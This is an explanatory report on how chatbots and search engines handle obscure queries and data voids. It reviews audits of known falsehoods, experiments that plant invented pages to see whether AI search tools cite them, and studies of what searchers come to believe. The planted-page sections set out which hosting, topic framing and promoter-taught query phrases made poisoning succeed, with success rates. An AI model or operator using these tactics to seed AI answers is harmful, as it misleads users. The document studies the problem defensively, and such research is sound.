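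The fact-checks may not explain the whole gap between 93 and 76 percent. Fact-checkers favor claims that have spread widely, and those claims also tend to get more news coverage, which could help a model on its own. Models did repeat the particular vocabulary of a published correction when it had appeared in time for their training, which is some evidence that the fact-checks themselves matter. The study describes this analysis as exploratory.

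The true gap could also be larger than the measured one. Researchers had already traced all 63 fabrications to known influence operations, so even the "unchecked" ones had received some expert attention. Models may do worse on a claim that no researcher has noticed.

Most of the failures in this study were uncertain answers. Across all the fabrications, models left the claim's truth unclear in 16 percent of answers and repeated the false claim in 3 percent. The published percentages imply that roughly 30 percent of answers concerned fact-checked claims, so even if every repetition concerned an unchecked claim, models repeated unchecked claims at most about 4 or 5 percent of the time. If nobody has checked a claim and the model has found no good evidence either way, saying that it can't tell may be the most honest answer available, though the study treats uncertain answers as a weakness.

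A published fact-check doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will answer correctly. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after writing about them, and got misinformation both times. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims that the US fact-checker PolitiFact had already published verdicts on, and found that web search improved their performance only moderately. The study's remedy was to give the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles directly. A fact-check evidently helps only if the chatbot finds it and uses it properly.

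Testing chatbots on known false claims can also make them look worse than they are in ordinary use, since most people's questions don't repeat a propaganda story. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) tested five models on questions that software generated from samples of Russian propaganda and news items. They found substantially lower rates of propaganda than earlier small audits had suggested, particularly for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. An audit can therefore overstate how often people encounter falsehoods in general while understating how often chatbots fail on an unchecked claim.

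Audits that use only false claims also reward chatbots for doubting everything. In NPR's test, a chatbot could have scored 100 percent by rejecting every story and giving a plausible reason.

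## Experiments that plant invented pages

An audit built on known falsehoods can't test claims that nobody has checked. Researchers can test these by inventing a claim. They then know that it's false, that no fact-checker has looked at it, and that every page supporting it is their own. They publish a page, give search engines time to find it, and ask chatbots about the subject.

### Planted pages and markers

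A planted page is a page of invented, harmless content that researchers publish to see whether search systems use it. It contains markers, which are made-up phrases or figures that appear nowhere else. For example, Guerra and colleagues published a page explaining why the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. It mentioned a nonexistent "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". A chatbot that mentions this study almost certainly got it from the page, even if it gives no link.

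A link shows that the chatbot selected the page as a source, and a marker shows that the answer includes something from the page. Neither shows that the chatbot presented the claim as true.

People had used invented content this way before. In early 2024, the Swedish researcher Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. She wanted to trace how AI systems process and pass on information, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Within weeks, major chatbots were diagnosing people with bixonimania (Reuther, 2026, *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*). In March 2026, an industry insider spread invented reviews of a nonexistent smartwatch, the Apollo-9, for a Chinese television program. Three days later, several chatbots were recommending the watch (China Media Project, 2026).

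Thomas Germain's hot dog article was a planted page too. He writes, in an account reprinted by the Namibian Sun (2026), that chatbot answers sometimes included a caveat that his ranking might be a joke. After he added a line to the article stating that it wasn't satire, the answers seemed to treat it more seriously for a while. These demonstrations show that planting can work, but none covered enough subjects to show how often it does.

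A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one, because if an answer contains neither a link nor a marker, the chatbot may have read the page and rejected it, or it may never have found the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) uses a stricter setup, with codes on pages hosted on the researchers' own servers. The access log records every request, so the researchers can tell whether a tool fetched a page that it didn't use. But they give the tool the page's address, so this setup tests how tools read pages rather than how they find them.

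### One page for each of 56 voids

Guerra and colleagues tested how often a single page could exploit a data void. Two researchers drafted 90 ideas for voids, and the team kept 56 after discarding those that already had good coverage, overlapped with existing conspiracy theories or might cause harm. The 56 covered the five types of void that Golebiewski and boyd described, with 10 to 12 of each. The team used ChatGPT to write one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each void, and two researchers checked every page against its plan.

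Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the subjects. It denied the claim for 17 of them and related it to something real for the other six.

Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a neutral, an excited and a skeptical question about each subject. This produced nine answers per subject and 504 in all. They used the models current in early 2026.

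The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31 percent. In 144 of these, the chatbot used the page's content and linked to it. In five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the page among its sources. The page appeared in at least one answer for 33 of the 56 voids.

### Hosting mattered most

The 31 percent is an average over three kinds of website, in a mix the researchers chose. They put 20 pages on a site that was more than six years old and already had links from elsewhere. Another 21 went on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 went on new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

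| Where the page was | Voids | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row are probably there because search engines hadn't indexed those pages, not because they judged the pages to be low quality, although the researchers couldn't see which crawlers had visited the new sites. The result still supports one objection to the theory about rare queries, that many unreliable pages never get far enough in the search process to need filtering.

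Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbots, and their tests ruled out a large average difference. But the table shows two large differences that cancel out in the average. Gemini drew on pages from the established site about twice as often as ChatGPT did, and on pages from the new, submitted sites only a third as often. In each row, the three chatbots answered questions about the same voids, so a difference in subjects can't explain this. Gemini seems to have relied much more on a site's standing, which made its users less likely to get answers based on the new sites but more likely to get answers based on the established one.

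The way the page was written mattered much less. The researchers gave 46 pages five features that had correlated with being found or cited in an earlier test, and left those features out of the other ten. The features made no measurable difference, and the researchers could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds. This may be because such features help a page beat its competitors, and a page in a data void has hardly any.

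### Breaking news and conspiracy questions

Success also depended on the type of void. After adjusting for hosting, chatbot and other factors, breaking news had an odds ratio of 3.57 relative to the average of all five types, and questions built around a conspiracy had one of 0.29. Odds here are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If the average type succeeded 25 percent of the time, these ratios would correspond to success rates of about 54 percent for breaking news and 9 percent for conspiracy questions.

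The unadjusted rates, added up from the results for individual voids, are closer together.

| Type of void | Voids | Planted page appeared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 49% | 3.57 |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33% | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 29% | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 27% | 0.74 |
| Problematic queries (conspiracies) | 11 | 19% | 0.29 |

The three middle types didn't differ reliably from the average. The published margins of error also look too narrow, because each type covers about a dozen voids, which varied a lot. The gap between breaking news and conspiracy questions is probably large enough to still be reliable with wider margins.

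Guerra and colleagues suggest that a conspiratorial question may trigger a chatbot's safeguards, while a recent event may help a new page. This is only a hypothesis, since they could see the answers but not what produced them. If it's right, some safeguards respond to how a question sounds rather than to what is known about the sources. Those safeguards would help when someone asks about secret government plots, but not when someone asks whether Ulvexa is safe for a child.

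Individual voids give the hypothesis mixed support. A page claiming that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside appeared in none of its nine answers, even though it was on the established site. Conspiracy theories about 5G are well known, so the chatbots may have recognized the genre. Another page on that site claimed that companies set their marketing budgets by "team-excitement ratings", and it appeared in eight of nine answers. The study classed that claim as a conspiracy, but it doesn't sound much like one. A page about technology companies building a "global control grid" does sound like a conspiracy theory, yet it appeared in four of nine answers.

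The breaking-news voids were also unusually mild. To avoid doing harm, the researchers tied almost all of them to events such as trade fairs and conferences, where few reporters or officials would contradict a silly claim. The one exception, a nonsensical story about an acrylic-nails company tied to the heavily covered Epstein files, appeared in one of nine answers. That result can't show that heavy coverage protects people, because a page about a fungus-based plastic at a renewable energy meeting appeared no more often.

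Users could do little to protect themselves by changing the tone of their questions. The planted page appeared in 34 percent of answers to excited questions, 31 percent for neutral ones and 28 percent for skeptical ones, but these differences could be due to chance. About a quarter of the answers that cited or used a planted page included some kind of warning.

In a further test, the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, to simulate a user whom a promoter had taught what to ask. The page then appeared in 39 percent of answers, up from 31 percent. The rise is modest, but it occurred with all three chatbots and is consistent with how search directives work.

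### An invented concept and a familiar debate

Guerra and colleagues tested only data voids, so they had no well-covered subjects for comparison. Liu and colleagues came closer to such a comparison, because one of their subjects already had plenty of coverage. They studied four AI search tools used mainly in English, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and six used mainly in Chinese.

They began by asking each tool 120 ordinary questions to see which websites it cited most. Then, in April 2026, they published 27 articles on nine platforms that the tools often cited and that ordinary users could post on. Each platform got one article on each of three subjects:

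- An invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly improved fuel tanks in low gravity.
- An invented product, a split keyboard said to reduce wrist pressure.
- A real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles on this subject cited a nonexistent report, whose name and figures served as markers.

Every day for a week, the researchers asked each tool five questions about each subject. The best-known results include only the answers a tool gave on or after the day it first cited a planted article on that subject.

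| Subject | Tools that ever cited it | Cited, after first citation | Markers, after first citation | Cited, whole week (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |

Counting from the first citation separates a tool's choice of sources from the time it takes to discover a new page. But it also guarantees at least one success for every tool it includes and leaves out the tools that never cited the article. Tencent's Yuanbao scored 100 percent on the invented concept because it cited the articles in all five of its answers on the last day, although none of those answers contained a marker.

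Over the full week, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited planted articles, and 7.5 percent contained markers. The study doesn't give whole-week citation rates for each subject, so the last column estimates them by assuming that the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the subjects. Counting from the start of the week instead of the day of the first citation adds answers but no citations, so the counts remain 129 for the concept, 31 for the product and 16 for the opinion.

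These whole-week figures are lower, but they show a stronger contrast between the invented concept and the familiar debate. The concept's citation rate is about eight times the opinion's over the whole week, compared with just over three times after first citation. Of the nine tools that cited either subject, eight cited the concept more often, and only Alibaba's Qwen cited the opinion more often.

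The invented product fits this pattern less well. Nobody had written about that keyboard before either, yet its markers were almost as rare in the answers as those for the opinion. This is probably because the researchers asked shopping questions, such as which keyboard would suit a certain use, and many pages answer those without mentioning the invented model.

Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of prior coverage, noting that the subject, the amount of competing material and the purpose of the questions all changed together. They also tested only one subject of each kind, so even with hundreds of answers, the comparison is between three subjects.

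### Measuring prior coverage

To confirm that their invented subjects were new, Liu and colleagues calculated what they call prior knowledge density. They asked each tool about a subject $t$ before publishing anything. If tool $i$ gave an answer with at least one factual claim specific to the subject, they set $S_i(t)$ to 1, and otherwise to 0. The measure is the share of the $N$ tools that had something to say:

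$$\text{PKD}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

If three of the ten tools had given such an answer about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, its score would have been 0.3. The researchers required a score below 0.05. With ten tools, the score moves in steps of 0.1, so the protocol met this requirement only if no tool gave such an answer.

This is a sensible check that a subject is new, but it is a limited measure of obscurity because it doesn't count pages or assess their reliability. The score would also rise if a tool made up a specific claim. This can happen, since three of the 23 answers that Guerra and colleagues collected before publishing their pages contained unsupported claims.

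The bigger limitation is that the study never measured how much coverage the debate about programmers had, although that was the one subject where the amount would have been informative. The debate would have scored high, so the researchers checked only whether their markers had appeared before, and they hadn't. The results therefore compare "nothing" with "a lot", and can't show how quickly a planted page loses influence as reliable pages accumulate.

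### Ten more invented subjects

The result for the invented concept mostly held when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park. They published three posts about each and collected 210 answers per subject over a week. For nine of the ten, the answers included citations and markers.

Across all 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited a planted post and 28.8 percent contained a marker. These rates cover the whole week, so they are directly comparable with the earlier 17.5 and 7.5 percent. Markers appeared almost as often as citations, which suggests that the tools usually repeated the posts' content rather than just linking to it.

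Results varied widely by subject. A photography project was cited in 58 percent of answers, while an aroma storage box was never cited, apparently because the tools misread its name as something else. The three consumer products (a smart-home device, a toy and the storage box) averaged 15 percent, and the seven other subjects averaged 40 percent. This grouping was made after the results were known and covers few subjects, but it is consistent with the keyboard's weak result. DeepSeek did not cite any of the ten subjects, and it had not cited the three earlier ones either.

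Obscurity alone wasn't enough to get a page cited. In another experiment, the researchers wrote conflicting articles about five little-known travel destinations. For each place, they put one article on a platform that the AI tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The often-cited platform produced the first citation or marker all five times. In one case, the researchers posted 40 articles on their own WordPress site and got no citation within a week. Germain's personal site did far better, so a small site isn't always at a disadvantage. Still, both sets of experiments suggest that where a page is hosted strongly affects whether it gets cited.

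The effects could also outlast the pages, since deleting a page doesn't remove every copy or summary of it. Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles after 11 days, and some tools still cited them over the next four days. The fake bixonimania preprints had a more lasting effect, as peer-reviewed papers later cited them, according to Reuther.

### One false page among many true ones

A planted page can succeed even when reliable pages exist. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four simulated webs containing 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events. They asked 587 questions twice, once with normal search results and once with a single false article at the top of the first results page. Accurate articles supported the answer to every question.

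With the false article in place, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4 to 16.7 percent. The models could search up to 100 times, but GPT-5 did almost no extra searching for confirmation, averaging 6.6 searches and page visits with the false article and 6.5 without it. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 93 percent with the false article and 98 percent without it.

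Only the false article differed between the two conditions, so it must have caused the drop. That makes this a cleaner experiment than either test on the live web. The experiment also shows that reliable search results don't help much if the model stops at a bad page. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check more sources.

However, the researchers placed the false article at the top themselves. On the live web, someone trying to mislead people about vaccines has to outrank health agencies and medical journals, while Ulvexa's promoters have no competition. Much of the harm from scarcity may therefore come from making the top position easy to reach. The models also had no background knowledge to fall back on, because Shah and Ozgur had removed questions that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching. In terms of the three meanings of obscurity, their subjects were unfamiliar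 to the model but covered by plenty of reliable pages.

### How far these experiments isolate obscurity

An invented subject is obscure in all three senses, because it has no searchers, no reliable pages and no reviews. When a planted page about it succeeds, the experiment can't show which kind of obscurity caused this.

Invented subjects also have less written about them than most real ones. Even Harrold-Oklaunion has a Wikipedia entry and a few news stories. Most rare queries probably have a level of coverage between that of such a place and that of the debate about programmers, and this is the range with the least evidence. The travel experiment used real, little-known destinations, but it compared publishing platforms, not levels of coverage.

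Both live-web studies also measure only what happens after someone asks the question. Nobody would ask about the Cactus Gravity Protocol without hearing of it first, and Guerra and colleagues assume that a promoter has already persuaded the user to look. Their 31 percent is the chance that a planted page appears after that. The chance that an ordinary search goes wrong also depends on how many people a promoter can reach.

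Safety rules also limit which subjects these experiments cover. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and emergencies. Guerra and colleagues included health and politics but avoided medical advice and real people, and their results didn't differ significantly by subject area. But AI companies may apply stricter safeguards to questions about drug doses or voting, so success rates from harmless subjects may not apply to those questions.

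Guerra and colleagues say they didn't compare data voids with well-covered subjects because planting falsehoods about something like vaccines would be harder to justify, and because success varied so much from one void to another that a difference between two sets of subjects could have other causes. A future experiment might avoid both problems by varying how much coverage invented subjects get. Researchers could invent 40 harmless subjects and plant one odd claim about each. For a randomly chosen half, they would also publish several pages on other sites that agree with one another and contradict the claim. Because the half was chosen at random, a consistent difference between the two halves would show the effect of coverage.

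Such an experiment would still need a better measure of success than a citation. In both studies, an answer that says "one blog claims this, but I can't confirm it" counts the same as one that repeats the claim as fact, as long as both link to the planted page. Counting markers doesn't solve this, because Guerra and colleagues counted a marker even when the chatbot expressed doubt about it. The planted pages clearly reached many answers, but a cautious answer might leave the reader better informed.

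## Experiments on what searchers come to believe

Planted pages can get into search results and chatbot answers, but they do harm only if people believe them. Researchers test whether people do by showing participants a claim, letting some search or read an answer, and then asking everyone what they believe.

### Searching to check a news story

Media literacy guides often tell people to look up a suspicious story online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five studies in the United States between 2019 and 2021. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within three days of publication. Participants rated each article as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their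 most common verdict counted as the right answer. The researchers could therefore use articles whose claims had no published fact-check, which many chatbot audits cannot do.

In the first study, one group searched before rating the articles and another didn't. The group that didn't search rated false articles as true about 30 percent of the time, and searching raised that rate by 5.7 percentage points. In the second study, people rated a false article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated it false, 17.6 percent switched to "true", while only 5.8 percent of those who had believed it switched to "false".

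The last three columns show how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

| Study | People who rated a false article | False articles | True articles, low-quality sites | True articles, mainstream sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, two groups | 1,748 | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2. New articles, before and after searching | 1,010 | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 (may be chance) |
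| 3. Study 2's articles, 3 to 5 months later | 982 | +6.6 | +11.5 | No clear change |
| 4. New Covid articles, before and after searching | 386 | +6.7 | +8.5 | No clear change |
| 5. New articles, two groups, Google only | 1,072 | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

In every study, searching increased belief most for true stories on low-quality sites. Aslett and colleagues suggest that when people don't recognize a source, finding similar coverage elsewhere reassures them. Copies of a false story on several sites would reassure them equally well.

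Whether searching does more harm than good therefore depends on what people look up. Suppose someone checks 100 stories, 80 of them true. At the first study's rates, searching would lead them to believe about six more true stories and one more false one. At the second study's rates, they would believe between one and two more of each.

The largest effect, in the fifth study, is the least secure because participants had to install a browser extension, and 62 percent of those in the search group dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the others. The second, third and fourth studies had no group that reconsidered an article without searching, so some people may have changed their minds by thinking about it again. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately, and searching had less effect on belief in the articles they most agreed were false.

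Other studies have found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average credibility rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, although they were already doubtful before searching. *Althea* (2026), a test of an AI fact-checking assistant, found that people who did their own searches judged 73 percent of claims correctly, compared with 59 percent in a control group. People who used the assistant judged about 84 percent correctly. These results may differ from those of Aslett and colleagues largely because the claims were different. Aslett and colleagues mostly used stories only a day or two old.

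### Were bad results to blame?

The browser extension in the fifth study recorded the top ten Google results. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated as unreliable, compared with 15 percent of those who searched about a true one. Searchers were more likely than the control group to believe the false article when at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites, but not when all the results came from very reliable sites.

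This is what the data-void theory predicts, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to good or bad results, so those who got bad results may already have been more inclined to believe the story. Judging from the published sample sizes, only about 60 ratings came from people who saw only very reliable sites, so an effect in that group could easily have gone unnoticed.

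Search results depended heavily on the words people typed. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. Part of this gap arose because searches returned the article itself, and excluding it lowered the figures to 57 and 18 percent.

One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63 percent returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable publishers had little reason to use the phrase, so it worked much like the invented terms that manipulators promote when they tell people to do their own research.

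However, only about 9 percent of queries were an exact copy of a headline or address. At the rates above, these would account for roughly a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site, so persuading people to use their own words would not solve most of the problem.

### Did more coverage help?

The fourth study used only articles about Covid, in mid-2020, when reliable news organizations were covering the subject heavily. Searching raised belief in false articles by 6.7 points, almost the same as in the second study. If a shortage of reliable pages causes false beliefs, the increase should have been smaller.

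This is weak evidence against the theory. With only 386 people and 13 false articles, the margin of error runs from about 0 to 13 points, so the true effect could have been half as large as in the second study, or nearly twice as large. Also, a particular false claim about Covid may have had no direct rebuttal, even though thousands of pages discussed the disease.

The third study used the same articles as the second, but three to five months later, when fact-checkers and reporters had had time to respond. The effect fell only from 7.1 to 6.6 points. The researchers didn't measure how many reliable pages had appeared by then, so the voids may not have filled. All five studies used popular articles, so they are a poor guide to claims that hardly anyone looks up.

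### Search rankings and undecided voters

A separate series of experiments changed the order of search results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the first set in 2015, and Epstein (2023) included it in his testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of political candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine whose results favored one candidate, the opponent or neither, and chose again.

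The largest US experiment asked 2,100 Americans about an Australian election that had already taken place. Another involved 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. The researchers measured what they called vote manipulation power. If $x$ people choose the favored candidate before searching and $x'$ choose that candidate afterward, it is:

$$\text{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

In the large US experiment, the number of participants who preferred the candidate their search results favored rose from 701 to 961, an increase of 37.1 percent. Since 1,400 people had seen biased results, the net shift was 260 out of 1,400, or about 19 percentage points. In India the increase was 10.6 percent. If about a third of the Indian participants initially preferred the candidate their results favored, the net shift there was only about 3.5 points.

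Readers can easily mistake this measure for the share of voters who changed their minds. It reached 80 percent among moderate Republicans in the US experiment, and Epstein has since said that biased rankings can shift up to 80 percent of voters in some groups. In *Watching the watchers*, the German computer scientist Katharina Zweig examines this claim and the abstract's figure of "20% or more". According to slides hosted by her university, RPTU (2017), the claim is mathematically flawed and the effect is 2 to 4 percent, which could still decide an election in the United States, but probably not in Germany.

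Another objection is that real voters don't behave like the participants. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* points out that not everyone uses a search engine to research candidates, and that the study assumed the effect was equally strong for every undecided voter. The researchers also measured preferences immediately after a single search, whereas voters in a real campaign have days or weeks to hear from the other side.

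These experiments show that order matters when sources are plentiful, which they aren't in a data void. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, a 2017 follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, every group could open the same 30 web pages, half favoring each candidate. Someone who doubted the first page could scroll down and find the opposing view. A parent searching for Ulvexa can't do this, because the promoters wrote every page. The participants were also choosing between candidates, which is a matter of preference, unlike the factual question of whether a supplement is safe.

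The findings on familiarity are more relevant to obscure subjects, but they are inconsistent. In the US experiment, the measure was 38.7 percent among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3 percent among those who knew more. In India, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2017 follow-up, which used a British election, people who knew more about the candidates shifted less when the search results favored David Cameron but more when they favored Ed Miliband.

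Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, extended the method to artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. They recruited 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on these subjects. Biased rankings increased support for the favored view by 25, 31 and 18 percent respectively. The effect evidently isn't limited to elections, but these subjects are widely debated, and the researchers again had plenty of pages supporting each side.

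### Warnings

The 2017 experiments, with 3,600 participants, also tested alerts. Without an alert, biased rankings increased votes for the favored candidate by 39.0 percent. A banner naming the favored candidate cut this to 22.1 percent, and adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8 percent. Only alternating the results between the two candidates prevented the effect completely.

Epstein and colleagues could write such specific alerts because independent raters had already judged every page. Probably nobody has judged the pages that a rare query returns. Alternating the results doesn't work either if all the pages take the same side. The researchers also describe an earlier test in which general warnings about misleading vaccine information had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts, and a data void contains few reliable facts.

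General warnings can also reduce trust in good pages. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, ran three experiments with 3,196 people, using mock Google pages about Covid. In the third, some participants saw a banner with the researchers' own warning that the sources' reputations were unknown. Others saw a rarely used Google banner stating that results were changing quickly.

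The unknown-reputation banner lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale, while Google's banner had no measurable effect. Trust in false results fell by a similar amount under the unknown-reputation banner, but too few people rated them to rule out chance. If trust in both really falls equally, the banner makes people more cautious without helping them tell good pages from bad ones.

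The participants weren't necessarily mistaken. The researchers had put accurate text under the names of little-known websites, so a warning that the sites' reputations were unknown was true. Williams-Ceci and colleagues accept that lower trust could be rational, although a search engine's operator wouldn't want it. A quarter-point drop also seems a small drawback if the warning stops someone from acting on dangerous advice, which the experiment didn't measure.

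The first two experiments roughly compare familiar and unfamiliar sources. Both used the same questions about vaccine safety and the same text. With the original sources, people trusted accurate results 1.70 points more than false ones. The second experiment replaced those sources with little-known sites, and the gap shrank to 0.91 points. It also changed the wording of the trust question and used new participants, so unfamiliar names may not explain the whole difference. But people plausibly rely heavily on names they recognize, and an obscure search may return none.

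The participants still generally distrusted the false results, and only 2.6 percent of those who saw one clicked on it. But the researchers had chosen extreme claims, and in the third experiment they wrote some themselves, such as one calling Covid a hoax. Most people know enough about Covid to reject that. A moderately worded false page about Ulvexa would be much harder to recognize as false, because they know nothing about the subject.

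Each step down the search results cut the odds that someone would click on an accurate result by 16 percent, but lower results scored no worse for trustworthiness. The top results may therefore persuade people because they get read, not because people take a high position as a sign of quality.

### Chatbot answers and lists of links

Someone who asks a chatbot may never see the websites' names. This seems to do little harm on well-covered subjects. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in the UK researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. The researchers concluded that the shift to AI for political information may not increase belief in misinformation.

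*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) compared correction formats more directly, using real photographs with false captions. One photograph showed Singapore's president with the president of Ukraine, but its caption was about a visiting "New Zealand Prime Minister Larry Laxson". About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot, or no correction.

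Jaidka and colleagues tested a chatbot, links and a written explanation as ways to correct false photo captions. The chatbot improved people's accuracy by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while the links and the explanation produced no clear improvement. All three made people less willing to share false captions. The study compared each format with no correction rather than with the others, so the chatbot's lead over the links could be due to chance. That lead had disappeared a week later. The researchers supplied a reliable source for every photograph, so they tested how best to present a correction, not what happens when none exists.

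They also describe an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Those who got political information from a chatbot felt more confident than those who read the same information as a list, but were worse at telling true claims from false ones. In a small study of 67 people reported by MIT News, participants were better at spotting fake news with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen.

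*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) gave each of 261 people one of three health questions, such as whether antioxidants help with female infertility. Participants knew little about the subjects, with average familiarity ranging from 1.8 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale. They saw a list of ten links, an AI summary or a conversational assistant, and more than a third still opened no search results. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites similar behavior on Google, where people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one.

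Citations can reassure people who don't open the sources. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 people, some of whom saw AI answers with references. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, references increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. Trust in turn makes a bad answer more harmful. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that one-sided summaries were more persuasive to people who trusted AI.

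None of these experiments varied how obscure a claim was while keeping everything else the same. Some measured how much participants already knew, but a subject can be new to a reader and still have hundreds of reliable pages about it. We therefore don't know whether a false answer is more persuasive in a data void. It could be, because nothing contradicts it, but someone who sees only three unfamiliar websites, all praising the same supplement, might become suspicious, particularly if the search engine shows them as a list.

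## Benchmarks that split questions by popularity

Some tests of language models compare popular subjects with obscure ones, which the experiments on searchers do not. Researchers take a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), sort the questions by how popular their subjects are, and compare a model's accuracy on the popular and rare ones. The results clearly show that models are less accurate on rare subjects. They are much weaker evidence of whether a chatbot relies on bad pages, because the researchers chose questions that a good source can answer.

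### Measures of popularity

A search engine's query logs would be the best measure of how often people ask a question. But as Sun, Xu and colleagues note in *Head-to-Tail* (2023), the logs of the major search engines and language models aren't public, so researchers use substitutes.

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Query logs | How often people ask | How many reliable pages exist |
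| Wikipedia page views | Readers' interest in a subject | Interest in one particular fact about it |
| Votes on a site such as IMDb | Interest in a film | People who look it up without voting |
| Links between Wikipedia articles | Attention from Wikipedia's editors | Readers' interest, and pages elsewhere |
| Number of facts in a database | How much contributors have recorded | Whether anyone looks the subject up |
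| Documents in a model's training text | How much people have written | Whether the documents are accurate |

The first three measure demand, and the last three roughly measure supply. None shows whether a rater or fact-checker has looked at the subject. Sun and colleagues often found that demand and supply rise together, since more is recorded about popular people. But the health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya had high demand and few reliable pages, and a benchmark based on page views would probably class the diseases in those searches as popular.

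Most of these measures apply to a subject as a whole, so a question about the name of Albert Einstein's landlord would count as popular even though very few people ask it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, came closer to measuring coverage of a particular fact. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They also tried counting documents by the subject alone or the answer alone. For questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, neither count predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

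Even the better count is approximate. The researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something relevant, and 40 percent were no use.

Benchmarks also define "rare" differently. Sun and colleagues ranked subjects by popularity and split them into three groups with equal total popularity. For films and other titles on IMDb, they measured popularity by votes, which put 767 titles in the top group, 4,113 in the middle and about 7.5 million in the tail. The tail held 99.9 percent of those titles, but only 83 percent of the subjects in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, where they measured popularity by the number of recorded facts. Accuracy on "rare" questions is therefore hard to compare across benchmarks.

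### What models remember

Kandpal and colleagues found a strong link between a model's accuracy and the amount of relevant text in its training data. They tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions without letting it search. Its accuracy rose from 25 percent on questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55 percent on those with about 10,000.

Two further tests suggest that rare questions aren't simply harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions before the second training. Accuracy changed little on questions with few relevant documents, which the model had mostly failed to answer the first time, but it fell sharply on questions that had originally had many, so the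 missing text must have caused at least part of that drop.

Different collections of training text also had similar gaps. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each question in five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models from different companies are probably weak on the same subjects, so asking a second chatbot may be a poor check on the first.

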